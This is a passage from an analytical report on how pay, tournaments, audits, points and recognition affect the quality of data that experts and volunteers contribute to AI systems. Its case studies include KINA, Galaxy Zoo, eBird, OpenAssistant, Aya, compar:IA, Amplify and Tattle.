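Jin and colleagues prove that such a tournament produces reviews at least as good as flat pay does, meaning that at least as large a share of reviews exceeds any given level of quality. The proof assumes that care tends to improve a review, that scores rise with quality apart from random noise, and that reviewers' costs and errors are independent. It does not show that reviewers report honestly or rule out collusion between people who meet repeatedly.

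The comparison also assumes that, on flat pay, anyone who finds care even slightly burdensome will be careless. But many NGO lawyers would feel worse after a sloppy review than after a long one. In the model's terms, their cost of care is negative, so they would be careful without a bonus. The model also leaves out motivation crowding, so it can't show whether competing with a colleague would weaken their sense of duty.

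The bonus can be smaller if reviewers value future work. Suppose carelessness raises the chance that the project drops a reviewer by two percentage points, and her place is worth $1,000 to her. Carelessness costs her $20 on average, so the bonus only has to cover the remaining $10, and anything over $40 is enough. If her place were worth more than $1,500, she would be careful on flat pay alone. A developer that offers a small group of lawyers steady work might therefore not need a tournament.

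KINA's description doesn't make clear what the reviewers' bonus rewards. The reviewers score each question on criteria such as factual accuracy, reliability of sources and logic, and the bonus goes to the reviewer with the higher total. Taken literally, this means the bonus goes to whoever gives the question better marks, which would encourage leniency. The proof requires a separate judgment of how good each review was, so a developer that copies the scheme would have to decide who makes that judgment and how. In the notice period example, a checker could reward the reviewer who noticed a missing jurisdiction, but in the courier example she might reward the reviewer whose outlook matched her own.

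### Audits, penalties and who gets to review

KINA's organisers also audit a random 5–10% of approved questions. If they find a flaw, they penalise both reviewers. The shared penalty is meant to deter pairs from approving everything, because neither reviewer can blame the other.

Penalties must be larger when audits are rarer. Suppose a careless reviewer is 40 percentage points more likely to approve a flawed question, and the organisers audit one question in ten and always recognise the flaw. Carelessness then raises her chance of a penalty by four percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $750 to outweigh the $30 she saves. If they audit one question in twenty, it must exceed $1,500. Few people would review questions under the threat of such penalties, so organisers are more likely to threaten the loss of future work. Under KINA's rules, a reviewer who repeatedly approves bad questions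 can be permanently removed and lose pay.

The project also screens people before it pays them. Applicants who want to write questions take a test in which they name the most authoritative publications in their field and say what they would do if reviewers sent their work back. They also choose the main reason their questions might fail repeatedly, from options that include a poor understanding of the standards, weak questions, overly subjective standards, and bad luck. Applicants can guess that they should blame themselves. Favoring that answer may help a project with clear rules run smoothly. But a lawyer who thinks the standards for answers about couriers are subjective would be right, and a developer might need her more than the applicants who accept the standards without complaint.

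Neither of the two running examples would fit easily into KINA. Its manual excludes "highly debated legal interpretations", which rules out the courier question. Reviewers must also reject questions that a model gets wrong only because it recalls a detail incorrectly, which probably rules out the notice period. Law and political science together account for 65 questions, and none of the eight subfields of law is labour law. These rules make the reviewers' work easier to score, so any success the tournament has in KINA may not carry over to the subjects where NGOs can contribute most.

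### What changed in KINA's logs

KINA reviewers handled about the first 1,000 submissions on flat pay, and later ones under the tournament with audits. Jin and colleagues compare the two periods:

| | Flat pay | Tournament and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that reviewers revised or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer found and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved questions that later failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

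All three changes fit the theory, because careful reviewers should find more flaws, find the same flaws as each other, and miss fewer. But the organisers did not assign questions or reviewers to the two schemes at random. Reviewers may have improved with practice, or better reviewers may have joined. The organisers also introduced the bonus and the audits together, so the audits alone could have produced the improvement.

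The first measure, which the paper calls the "caught-flaw rate", is weaker than its name suggests. It counts questions that reviewers revised or rejected, so it would also rise if submissions got worse or reviewers got fussier. The fall in audit failures is more convincing because it suggests that fewer bad questions got through, but it may be based on very few cases. If reviewers approved about 590 of the first 1,000 submissions and auditors checked 5–10% of those, 8.7% would be three to five questions. The paper also says that the flat-pay period had no audits, but doesn't explain where the audit figure for that period comes from.

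Jin and colleagues call the numbers preliminary and acknowledge the comparison does not prove causation. After the tournament, about a third of the final questions went through at least one more round of revision, in which AI agents searched for evidence against the explanation and rewrote the question, and a human reviewer checked the result.

The whole KINA project cost about $100,000, or $111 per published question. That total covers far more than bonuses, so KINA must have paid much less than the $150 in the example above. Humanity's Last Exam spent $200 per published question on prizes alone. The two projects checked their questions so differently that we can't tell from either figure what a reliable answer costs.

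### Curious experts and frequent calls

In a smaller project, 20 named contributors wrote 70 tasks in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics on a platform run by the company Portex. Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026), who present the tasks in *COMPOSITE-STEM*, saw no evidence of misaligned incentives and thought that much of the contributors' motivation was curiosity about how well AI understands their fields.

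Most of the contributors had already worked on Humanity's Last Exam or similar tests. If they wrote better questions for Portex, that would suggest the earlier errors came more from the process than from their character. But Waters and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks did not go through a full external audit, so nobody can compare the two sets of questions. They also work for Portex, and a company is badly placed to notice bad incentives on its own platform, particularly if contributors have a reason to hide them.

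How Portex worked with contributors may be more useful to a developer than its impression of their motives. Staff held several calls with them, tested draft tasks on models, and returned detailed reports so that the experts could fix errors. Contributors could also see how the models failed. This much contact is feasible with 20 people and 70 tasks, but the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could hardly have discussed 70,000 attempts with contributors. A project with a few legal clinics would be closer in size to Portex's.

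Portex's one game-like reward was its public leaderboards, which encouraged contributors to keep improving their tasks. Waters and colleagues call this "light gamification" and believe it made the tasks better, but they did not compare contributors who saw the leaderboards with those who did not.

### Professionals paid by the hour

Much expert data never appears in a public test. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit contractors, including lawyers, doctors and bankers, and sell their work to developers. Mercor has also published tests. One consists of 480 tasks in simulated workplaces. Another, as Waters and colleagues describe it, covers professional tasks in law, finance, consulting and medicine, and a language model grades the answers using a separate rubric for each task. A lawyer in this market may therefore spend more time writing grading criteria than correcting answers.

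Pay varies widely. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour, and 86% of respondents worried about paying their bills. The survey covered data work in general and reached people through organisations that campaign on the subject, so it does not show what experts such as lawyers earn. It suggests that the high rates in recruitment advertisements apply to only a small part of the industry.

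Paying a lawyer by the hour removes her incentive to avoid slow cases but rewards her for working slowly, so the company needs to check her hours or her output. Either check can cause problems for an NGO. Software that records her screen could capture a client's file, which may conflict with her duty of confidentiality. A target for tasks per hour avoids this problem but gives her a reason to prefer easy cases again.

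Companies also spend less on selecting experts than a law firm would. According to Bloomberg, a chatbot interviewed applicants to the OpenAI project for about 20 minutes, and the applicants then took tests on financial statements and modelling. Such tests suit knowledge with right answers, but a developer would learn little from them about whether an applicant has ever advised a courier or knows how clients react to advice that is correct but useless. References from a union or a legal clinic would probably be more informative.

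### Secrecy and disputes

Developers often want to hide their work, so contractors may work under a code name and sign an agreement not to discuss the project. Data companies also guard such information from each other. Scale AI sued Mercor and a former employee in federal court in California in September 2025, alleging that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents and tried to win one of Scale's customers for Mercor. Mercor denied any interest in Scale's trade secrets.

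Secrecy removes most of the recognition contributors could otherwise earn. Someone who wrote a question for Humanity's Last Exam could put the paper on her CV. A contractor who isn't allowed to name the client can't show her work to colleagues, and her union can't tell its members how it influenced a model. Secrecy also prevents outside audits like the one that found the errors in the public test, so the lack of published error rates for commercial data isn't evidence that the data is better.

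Secrecy does not always protect the workers either. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. Some listed contractors' private email addresses, and one spreadsheet sorted workers by whether managers considered them good or suspected them of cheating. Caseworkers whose job involves criticising employers have particular reason to worry about such records.

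The contractors' own employment status is also in dispute, so a labour lawyer could be correcting a model on employment status under a contract that leaves hers unclear. In May 2025 a worker filed a proposed class action in San Francisco against Surge AI, alleging that the company misclassified the people who produce its data as independent contractors and did not pay them for required training. The allegations are not proof, but the dispute closely resembles the one about couriers.

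Contracts of this kind can also end suddenly. In November 2025, workers told reporters that Mercor had closed a project for Meta with thousands of contractors and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. The formula in KINA suggests that fear of losing future work makes people more careful, but this fear may also make them more obedient. If the guidelines require a good answer to call couriers self-employed, a contractor who needs the next project is unlikely to argue, even though her disagreement may be her most valuable contribution.

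### AI-written answers and the fear of replacement

A contributor paid for her expertise can ask a chatbot to do the work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. The sample was small, the task suited chatbots, and the workers were not professionals. But models have improved greatly since then, so the temptation to use them is greater and their output is harder to recognise.

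Inc. magazine reported in June 2025, citing internal documents, that spam had troubled even a Scale AI project for Google meant for people with advanced degrees. KINA bans questions written entirely by AI and tells reviewers to reject submissions that show clear signs of it. This check mostly catches people who don't edit the AI's text.

When experts use a chatbot to write correction data, the harm depends on the case. If the chatbot gives the correct notice period of seven weeks and the lawyer checks it against the statute, the developer loses only part of the fee it paid her. In the courier case, an AI-written answer would be fluent, balanced and much like other models' answers. The developer would be paying to train its model on another model's output while believing that it came from a legal clinic. Asking for information that a chatbot could not have, such as the questions real couriers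 ask before they understand their contracts, may help more than banning chatbots. The lawyer would need to remove anything that identifies a client.

Experts may also fear that they are training their own replacement. The bankers in the OpenAI project were helping to automate junior bankers' work, and a lawyer who writes rubrics for contracts is in a similar position. If she refused, the developer would hire someone else, and she would lose the fee without protecting her profession. So it makes sense for many individuals to accept, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Those who object most strongly may stay away, which changes the range of opinion in the data, and some who accept may keep their best methods to themselves.

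This fear probably affects NGO staff differently. A clinic with a waiting list may be glad if a model can answer routine questions about notice periods. A union has more to lose, because advice on such questions is one reason people join. Unlike an individual contractor, it can also negotiate for all its caseworkers at once and refuse the work unless the developer accepts conditions on how it uses their answers.

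## Observations from citizen science and volunteer language projects

Unpaid volunteers have produced some of the largest collections of human judgments. In citizen science, members of the public classify or record things for researchers, and other projects have used similar methods to collect conversations, speech and ratings for language models. Unlike contractors, who may keep their disagreements to themselves because they need the next project, volunteers can leave at any time, so organisers have to attract them with an interesting task, a cause or recognition. These incentives also affect what people submit, and the older projects have had many years to learn how to correct for that.

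### Repeated judgments in Galaxy Zoo

Galaxy Zoo began in 2007 with almost 900,000 images of galaxies, far more than a few astronomers could sort by eye. Visitors to its website looked at one galaxy at a time and chose its type, such as elliptical or spiral. More than 100,000 people made about 40 million classifications, so each galaxy received roughly 40 independent opinions.

Asking several volunteers the same question works well when they are usually right and make different mistakes. If each volunteer is right 70% of the time on a question with two answers, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 39 is right over 99% of the time. Astronomers can also learn from a close vote, such as 21 to 18, that an image is ambiguous.

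The project also gave less weight to volunteers who often disagreed with everyone else. In the second version, which Willett and colleagues described in 2013, a volunteer's weight was:

w = min(1, (κ/0.6)^8.5)

κ measures a volunteer's consistency. On a yes-or-no question, it is the share of volunteers who gave the same answer as that volunteer, and the project averaged it over everything the volunteer had classified. About 95% of volunteers had a κ of at least 0.6 and kept full weight. The weight falls to 0.21 at a κ of 0.5 and to 0.003 at 0.3.

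This is a sensible way to remove careless clicking, but like the attentiveness filter for chatbot users, it could also remove a specialist's answers. If 90% of a lawyer's peers agree with her on half of her questions and only 10% on the other half, her κ is 0.5, the same as someone who answers by tossing a coin.

Averaging also can't remove a mistake that most people share. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones. To check whether the excess was real, the researchers showed them mirror images of some galaxies. A real excess would have reversed, but volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals, so the cause was human perception or the design of the website. A developer could run a similar test on lawyers by swapping the order of two answers, or by presenting the same facts once from the courier's side and once from the company's.

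In a survey of nearly 11,000 Galaxy Zoo volunteers, about 40% said their main motive was contributing to original research. People who answer such surveys are probably keener than the average volunteer. The motive also suits this task unusually well, because hardly anyone cares whether a particular galaxy is a spiral. A union caseworker may be just as eager to help but also care a great deal about which answer to a question about couriers is chosen.

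### Where birdwatchers look

Galaxy Zoo volunteers classified the images the website showed them, whereas birdwatchers who use eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, choose where to go and what to report. The site lists every species each birdwatcher has seen and ranks birdwatchers in each region by their number of species and checklists. Only a new species raises a birdwatcher's species total, which gives people a reason to visit famous lakes and travel to see rarities, although scientists also need to know about robins in ordinary fields.

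eBird keeps its rankings but asks for information that makes the bias measurable. Each checklist records the place, starting time, duration, distance walked and number of people in the group. Observers also state whether they listed every species they could identify, because the absence of a species from a complete list is also evidence.

Suppose 60 of 200 complete checklists from a lake include a kingfisher, and 3 of 10 from a stretch of farmland do. The lake has produced twenty times as many sightings, but the reporting rate is 30% in both places. Analysts would also adjust for the time spent and distance covered on each checklist. The reporting rate is less reliable where there are few visits, since a kingfisher on just one more of the ten farmland checklists would raise the rate there to 40%.

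Correction data needs the same kind of record. If a caseworker sends a developer 12 faulty answers about dismissal, she may have read 15 answers or 400, so the model's failure rate could be 80% or 3%. Asking her to log the answers she found acceptable, and how long she spent, would take little effort. The log would reveal which subjects nobody has examined, though not whether her objections were right.

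eBird uses filters and volunteer experts to check sightings. A filter flags a species or count that is unusual for the region and time of year, and a reviewer who knows the local birds may ask for a photograph or description. If the evidence is weak, eBird leaves the sighting out of its public data but lets the observer keep it on their personal list. This separates the record people collect for pleasure from the one scientists use, and probably makes rejection easier to accept.

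Rewards can also direct people to neglected places. A game called Avicaching gave eBird users in two counties in New York State points for visiting under-recorded locations, and about a fifth of birdwatching effort shifted to those locations. A developer could similarly offer more credit for questions about migrant couriers, as long as the developer, not the contributors, decides which topics count as rare.

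iNaturalist, where people post photographs of any wild organism, has less information about effort. An observation normally becomes "research grade" when at least two people, and more than two thirds of those who identify it, agree on the species. The site's best-known event, the City Nature Challenge, began in 2016 as a contest between Los Angeles and San Francisco and now involves cities around the world. It brings in many new observers, but it also produces a jump in records over a few spring days that has nothing to do with the number of plants and animals. The organisers dropped the competition between cities in 2020 because of the pandemic, and people still took part. A developer that runs a weekend event for legal clinics should expect a similar jump, and should not take it as evidence that models have become worse at employment law.

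### Points and peer ratings in OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT from volunteers' work. Contributors wrote both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant, then rated and ranked each other's messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. A few "power users" wrote a large part of them. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% were male, and the median age was 26. The organisers advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so it mostly describes active members.

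The project awarded points for each task and published daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing opening questions was particularly popular, while answering them took more care and often some research. The organisers therefore gave more points for answers and chose by lottery which questions would continue. Even so, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations (78%) consisted only of an opening question that was still unanswered at release. The points may have reduced the imbalance, but they did not remove it. A developer who invites people to report bad answers and to write better ones can therefore expect to receive far more reports than rewritten answers.

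Many of the points for an answer came later and depended on other users. Contributors earned more if users ranked their answer highly, and could lose points if users voted it down or marked it as spam. This gives contributors a reason to care about quality, but like any reward for agreement, it can penalise someone who is right when most others are wrong, such as a lawyer who alone knows that the law has changed.

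Instructions and rewards sometimes conflicted. Under the guidelines, contributors were supposed to keep answers concise, and raters were not supposed to rank answers by length. But the page for writing answers had a progress bar that encouraged longer messages. Nobody measured the bar's effect separately, so it is unclear whether it or the guidelines had more influence.

Some contributors pasted in text from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught, deleted their messages and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". They acknowledge that some of this text probably remains. Points gave people a reason to submit quickly, but ChatGPT was also new and easily available. The project had no comparison group without points, so it is unclear how much the points contributed to the pasting.

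Moderators had their own ranking, the Trollboard, which listed the users with the most reports and negative votes. Kilcher and colleagues found it effective because there were far more users than moderators. An automatic detector rated deleted messages about three times as obscene as those that stayed. This is good evidence that moderators removed offensive text, but little evidence of whether they could spot a legal error such as a wrong notice period. In a small project for lawyers, a Trollboard might just identify the person with the least popular opinion.

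### What happened when Aya changed its score

Aya, a project by the nonprofit arm of the AI company Cohere, asked for volunteers fluent in languages other than English. The volunteers wrote questions and answers and edited existing ones, producing a dataset of 204,114 examples in 65 languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. More than two thirds were aged 18 to 35, and about 68% were men.

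Contributors earned two points for adding a new example and up to three for reviewing an existing one. The three review points were one each for rating the example, editing the question and editing the answer. Contributors could filter the leaderboard by language, which let speakers of a smaller language compare themselves with each other instead of with the whole project.

These points rewarded quantity, which did not guarantee usable data. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the format, submitting the beginning of a passage and its continuation instead of a question and an answer. If all of these were new examples, they were worth 7,368 points.

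Halfway through the Aya project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score to reward quality as well as quantity. It encouraged more thorough edits, and one guideline was to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. The number of contributions and the length of answers then rose. Over the whole project, editing made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when another Aya contributor had written the original.

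The gain in quality is less certain. Reviewers approved longer examples more often, but the correlation was weak (0.27), so length explains only about 7% of the variation in approval. Reviewers also knew that the project favoured fuller answers, which may account for part of the correlation. Everyone received the new score at the same time, so publicity or the approaching deadline could have caused some of the increase in activity.

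Adding the jurisdiction and the section of the Act would improve an answer that says only "seven weeks". Adding a paragraph on the importance of knowing one's rights would make it worse, but a score based on length would reward both additions.

Authorship could not have been a reward for most contributors, since the paper on the dataset has 33 authors, about one for every 90 registered users. The organisers also sent gifts such as T-shirts to committed volunteers, but could not get them to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping one shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. Developers that promise small gifts to NGOs in many countries may have the most trouble delivering them to the people whose knowledge is rarest.

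### A language with one contributor

Aya's totals don't show how few people contributed in some languages. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer did all the writing and editing.

Peer review requires more than one contributor per language. English had 130, so other people could check an example and contribute to its author's quality score. Zulu had only one, so nobody else could edit the examples, and the data reflects that person's vocabulary, interests and view of the culture. The volunteer may have done excellent work, but the project could not confirm this through its own checks.

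Singh and colleagues see a similar risk in larger languages. Examples in French might cover the history and food of France in detail but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. A developer could have the same problem if it counted "labour law" as well covered because it had thousands of corrections, when all of them came from one clinic whose clients work in offices.

Small groups are also fragile. The Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar. Aya's organisers kept languages with at least 50 contributions, however few people made them. Requiring a minimum number of contributors would have excluded Zulu and Sindhi. For rare expertise, it seems better to keep the data and state how many people produced it.

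### Reading aloud and voting without an account

Mozilla's Common Voice, which began in 2017, collects recordings for speech recognition. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text. By late 2019, more than 50,000 people had contributed about 2,500 hours of audio. Contributors could set goals and appear on a leaderboard, or hide their names from it.

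Two matching votes are usually enough to settle whether a recording is valid, because the listener can see the correct sentence on the screen. Reviewers of correction data can make a similar check when they can compare a lawyer's answer with section 86, but not when they must judge how much emphasis a courier's right to send a substitute deserves.

Common Voice's main problems were with coverage. Men recorded much more than women in many languages, and in early releases many people read the same few sentences. Mozilla added more sentences and later let contributors describe their accents in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Each recording has an anonymous code for its speaker, so a developer can see how much of a language's data comes from one person and limit that person's share.

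France's compar:IA offers fewer rewards than the other projects. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and estimated energy use. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users need no account and receive no pay, rank or badge, although free access to more than a hundred models is a kind of reward.

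Without leaderboards, users have no score to chase, but they may still vote carelessly. Termignon and colleagues warn that some voters may not read both answers, and that voters may prefer answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis. An employee who doesn't know her notice period could easily prefer a warm, well-organised answer that says four weeks to a blunt one that correctly says seven.

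The lack of accounts protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but it leaves the site without the information that other projects use to correct their data. Nobody can recognise a careless voter across visits and give their votes less weight, or tell whether a few enthusiasts cast most of the votes. The site does not collect age, profession or education either. Schools and universities use it widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026, some of whom may take part because a teacher told them to.

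Because the government publishes the prompts, people also avoid confidential questions about their work. A filter excludes about 5% of conversations because they appear to contain personal data, and a labour lawyer would rarely submit a client's problem at all. The team proposes creating specialised arenas for professional fields, with selected participants, explicit consent and stricter access. These would lose some of the openness that attracted so many people, and would probably make questions of pay and recognition harder to avoid.

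### What motivates contributors to open language models

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They group the motives they heard into three kinds:

- social, such as wider access to AI, better coverage of neglected languages, and learning from others
- economic, such as careers, recognition and shared costs
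- technological, such as reproducible research and common standards

Most of the interviewees built or organised the projects, so the study is better evidence about organisers than about people who contributed data only briefly. Their accounts still suggest that volunteers respond to more than points. Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, offers mentoring in programming and academic writing, and several mentees went on to graduate degrees abroad. A young caseworker might value such training more than a badge, though an experienced lawyer probably would not. Authorship, which the Amplify Initiative has used as a reward, would also appeal most to people with academic plans.

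An Aya organiser told the researchers that data was often easier to collect in languages with few digital resources, because their speakers knew what it was like to be left out. Aya's figures support this only in part. Malagasy and Kurdish both belong to this group, but Malagasy received the most contributions of any language (14,597) and Kurdish the fewest (79). Speakers who feel left out evidently also need organisers, free time and reliable internet access to produce a dataset.

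Commitment to a cause also influences what volunteers contribute. Aya's volunteer coordinator for Telugu told a newspaper that contributors had included as many poems as they could find in a traditional form that chatbots handled badly. This was a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it means the form's share of the data reflects how much the volunteers valued it rather than how often Telugu speakers ask about it. Unions that want models to know about bogus self-employment could shift a dataset in the same way by submitting many cases, even if every case is accurate.

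Volunteers' enthusiasm is hard to sustain. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, has more than 3,500 passive members on its chat server and about 100 active ones. Masakhane decided to hire a community manager because the volunteers who had done that work kept leaving when their jobs or lives changed. Linåker and colleagues recommend creating this role as communities grow. Paying a coordinator but not the contributors may be a workable compromise for a network of NGOs, though it could cause resentment if the contributors' work is more demanding.

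### When only one person knows the answer

OpenAssistant collected at least three reviews of each message and merged several people's rankings into one using a method called ranked pairs. For every pair of answers, the method counts how many people preferred each. It then accepts the majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

This is a fair way to combine opinions when most reviewers understand the question. But in the dismissal case, only one lawyer in ten knows the new rule, so the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers know it is 2.8%. With 39 reviewers, the chance of a correct majority is practically zero. The repetition that makes Galaxy Zoo reliable would therefore make errors in this dataset more likely.

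Averaging many experts' answers to the same question would take a lot of their time. Classifying a galaxy takes seconds, but if 39 lawyers each spent half an hour on a question about couriers, a single answer would take almost 20 hours of work. If the lawyers have different clients and outlooks, the average of their answers may be a position that none of them would defend.

Under OpenAssistant's guidelines, people should skip a rating if they can't tell whether an answer is accurate. This precaution is useful when people know they are uninformed, but it doesn't help with lawyers who have missed a recent change in the law, because they have no reason to doubt themselves.

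Galaxy Zoo's most famous discovery came from a single volunteer rather than a majority. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a blue smudge near one of the galaxies and asked about it on the project's forum. The classification page had no button for reporting it. Astronomers pointed telescopes at the object, now called Hanny's Voorwerp, and found a huge cloud of glowing gas. A developer can give lawyers a similar way to report what its form leaves out, and can check a claim about the qualifying period against the regulations. If a caseworker says that an answer is technically correct but that couriers will misunderstand it, the closest available check is to show the answer to some couriers and ask them what they think it means.

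## Case studies of NGOs and professionals as contributors

Most volunteer projects accept anyone, but a few recent ones have recruited lawyers, nurses, journalists and activists for knowledge that the general public doesn't have. Social media companies have done something similar for longer by asking NGOs to report harmful posts. These are the closest existing cases to civil society experts, such as union caseworkers, correcting a model. None of them compared rewards, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice than of which reward works best.

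### Pay, certificates and authorship in five African countries

Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda ran the first pilot of the Amplify Initiative, which collects data on subjects and languages that models handle badly. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende et al., 2025) describes how the team trained 259 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, including physicians, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and human rights advocates. Of these experts, 155 wrote the 8,091 queries in the final dataset, an average of 52 each.

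The queries are adversarial, meaning the expert writes questions she expects a model to answer badly, such as whether men in Malawi even need mental health support. She then labels each one with its topic, the type of risk and the social group concerned. She doesn't write a better answer, which saves time and postpones the hardest disputes. A lawyer can ask about a courier's status without deciding how the answer should begin, but the developer still needs someone to judge the model's replies.

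Contributors worked in sprints of two to four weeks and could receive payment, a certificate or credit as data authors, depending on the country. The paper doesn't give the rates of pay or explain what happened to the 104 people who trained but did not become authors. Some may have run out of time, and reviewers may have rejected the work of others. A developer that trains legal experts may need to budget for training five people for every three contributors it needs.

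The Amplify app warned authors when a new query was off topic or too similar to one already in the dataset. After each sprint, team members who knew the language and region checked four things:

- whether the query was coherent
- whether it differed from the same author's other queries
- whether it reflected local knowledge or local misconceptions
- whether the labels fitted

The similarity check guards against near-copies, but it could also hide how common a problem is, because it discourages a second lawyer from reporting it. The four criteria don't include whether the query makes a model fail. The pilot therefore avoided the filter that let wrong answer keys into Humanity's Last Exam, but models may already answer some of its queries well.

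Rashid and colleagues found it hard to recruit practising professionals with long experience because they were busy. They turned to younger practitioners with advanced degrees and at least three years of work experience. The quality of the queries fell slightly, which they attribute to the younger group's weaker grasp of practical realities. They give no measurement of the fall, so it is hard to tell how much a developer should pay to avoid it. They expect that recruiting more senior people may affect compensation.

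Rashid and colleagues warn that legal requirements in Brazil may rule out paying experts directly, and they are considering authorship, community-building and recognised certification instead. A developer that pays Kenyan lawyers but gives Brazilian lawyers certificates may attract quite different people in each country, so it should be careful about attributing differences in their submissions to the countries themselves.

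In Uganda, where same-sex acts are a crime, some participants feared repercussions if they wrote adversarial queries about sexual orientation. Paying more would not remove that danger, and naming contributors publicly, as the paper does in its list of data authors, could increase it. Contributors who fear the authorities can choose another topic, and a reviewer who reads the accepted queries will not notice what is missing. Contributors should at least be able to take credit for some items and submit others anonymously.

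### Paying for discussion at Tattle

Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, builds datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or who work with victims. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) is a study of Tattle based partly on 12 interviews with contributors and staff. The lead author also followed Tattle's work from April to December 2024 and helped run one of its projects. The study could therefore cover debates about money that a published dataset would leave out. But contributors may have been reluctant to criticise Tattle in front of someone who worked with it.

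In the main project, 23 contributors helped write Hindi prompts that test whether language models respond safely to hate and sex-related crimes. They included social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. ML Commons, a consortium of companies and universities, funded the work as a pilot with a target of 2,000 prompts. The contributors met in six 90-minute online workshops, and Tattle paid each of them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India.

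Paying by time suited the work because many contributions were not prompts. Some people were uncomfortable with shared documents and preferred to describe real cases or stereotypes, which others then turned into prompts. A fee per prompt would have paid only the people who wrote the prompts, even when someone else had supplied the case. Tattle also limited the sessions to one a week and offered counselling because the material was distressing, and paying per prompt would have encouraged people to spend longer with it.

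Fewer people attended the workshops than Tattle had budgeted for, so it shared out the leftover money at 932 rupees per workshop attended, which raised pay by about 52%. Tattle paid this extra money after the work was finished and regardless of its quality, so the payment can't have affected the quality of the prompts, though it may make people more willing to return.

Most contributors told the researchers that they were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the project's goals. One, an assistant professor, compared the money to "a gift or a prize" and acknowledged that people without a salary might see it differently. A technology policy consultant who had contributed to an earlier project declined to join this one because the pay was too low. People who accept a rate are more likely to be satisfied with it, so an equal rate can favour those with secure jobs even when most contributors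 are satisfied. A similar project on employment law might attract salaried clinic staff but few self-employed lawyers.

Tattle learned that its approach looked expensive to funders and was unlikely to win money for larger datasets. Yet even if all 23 contributors had attended every workshop, their pay would have come to only about $4,200 including the extra payment, or some $2 for each planned prompt. That excludes staff time and counselling, which may have cost more. A data worker who had recently founded a firm said that new companies often quote very low rates to win contracts. A funder who compares bids by cost per prompt will favour those companies, because the price does not show what the prompts contain.

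### Why contributors left decisions to Tattle

Tattle also maintains a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, which social media companies could use to detect abuse. Tattle had to consider whether those companies should pay for the list, whether to share any income with contributors as royalties, and what rights contributors should keep over their work.

Most contributors thought these decisions were for Tattle to make. They considered dealing with platforms outside their expertise, and many had more urgent concerns. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. Where contributors had a preference, most wanted platforms to use the data, even for free, because it might protect someone. The exception was a contributor who had previously worked with Tattle as a researcher, who questioned the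 licence and wanted more independent control.

A say over how the data is used, which some people regard as the fairest reward, would have meant little to most of Tattle's 23 contributors. If Tattle had left the licence to whoever wanted to attend a meeting about it, one person might have decided for the whole group. The contributors' trust in Tattle is also not unlimited consent, because some of them associated the project with particular members of staff rather than the organisation, and those people may leave.

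A steward could ask contributors to decide only a few questions with clear consequences, such as whether a company may use the data without paying. At Tattle's rate, a 15-minute discussion at the end of the last workshop would have cost 300 rupees per person, or under $80 in total.

### "Sex-related crimes" or "sexual violence"

Tattle's contributors argued that the "sex-related crimes" category in ML Commons' safety framework should focus on sexual violence instead. The two overlap, but an act is violence because of what someone did to the victim, whether or not it is a crime under the law.

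They argue partly from expertise, since people who work with victims know about harm that the law overlooks. Indian criminal law, for example, has long exempted husbands from the charge of raping an adult wife, so a test limited to crimes might pass a model that helps a husband justify raping his wife. A definition based on crime can also cover consensual acts, such as some kinds of sex work. Contributors to the slur project similarly pointed out that some gendered insults demean sex work as a profession, and suggested a separate label for them.

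But the change also involves a judgment about what a safety test should protect people from. Someone could accept all these facts and still prefer the legal definition, perhaps because reviewers can look it up. The change therefore reflected both expertise and advocacy. The original category involved a judgment too, though it may have looked neutral because it came from the people who wrote the framework.

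A dataset can record the two parts separately. For a prompt that asks a model to justify marital rape, the record might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Legal definition | Outside the category, with the statute, country and date |
| Contributors' definition | Inside the category |
| Factual reason | Victims report this harm, with a source that a reviewer can check |
| Value judgment | The test should cover serious harm whether or not it is a crime |
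| Support | How many contributors agreed, and the reasons of those who did not |

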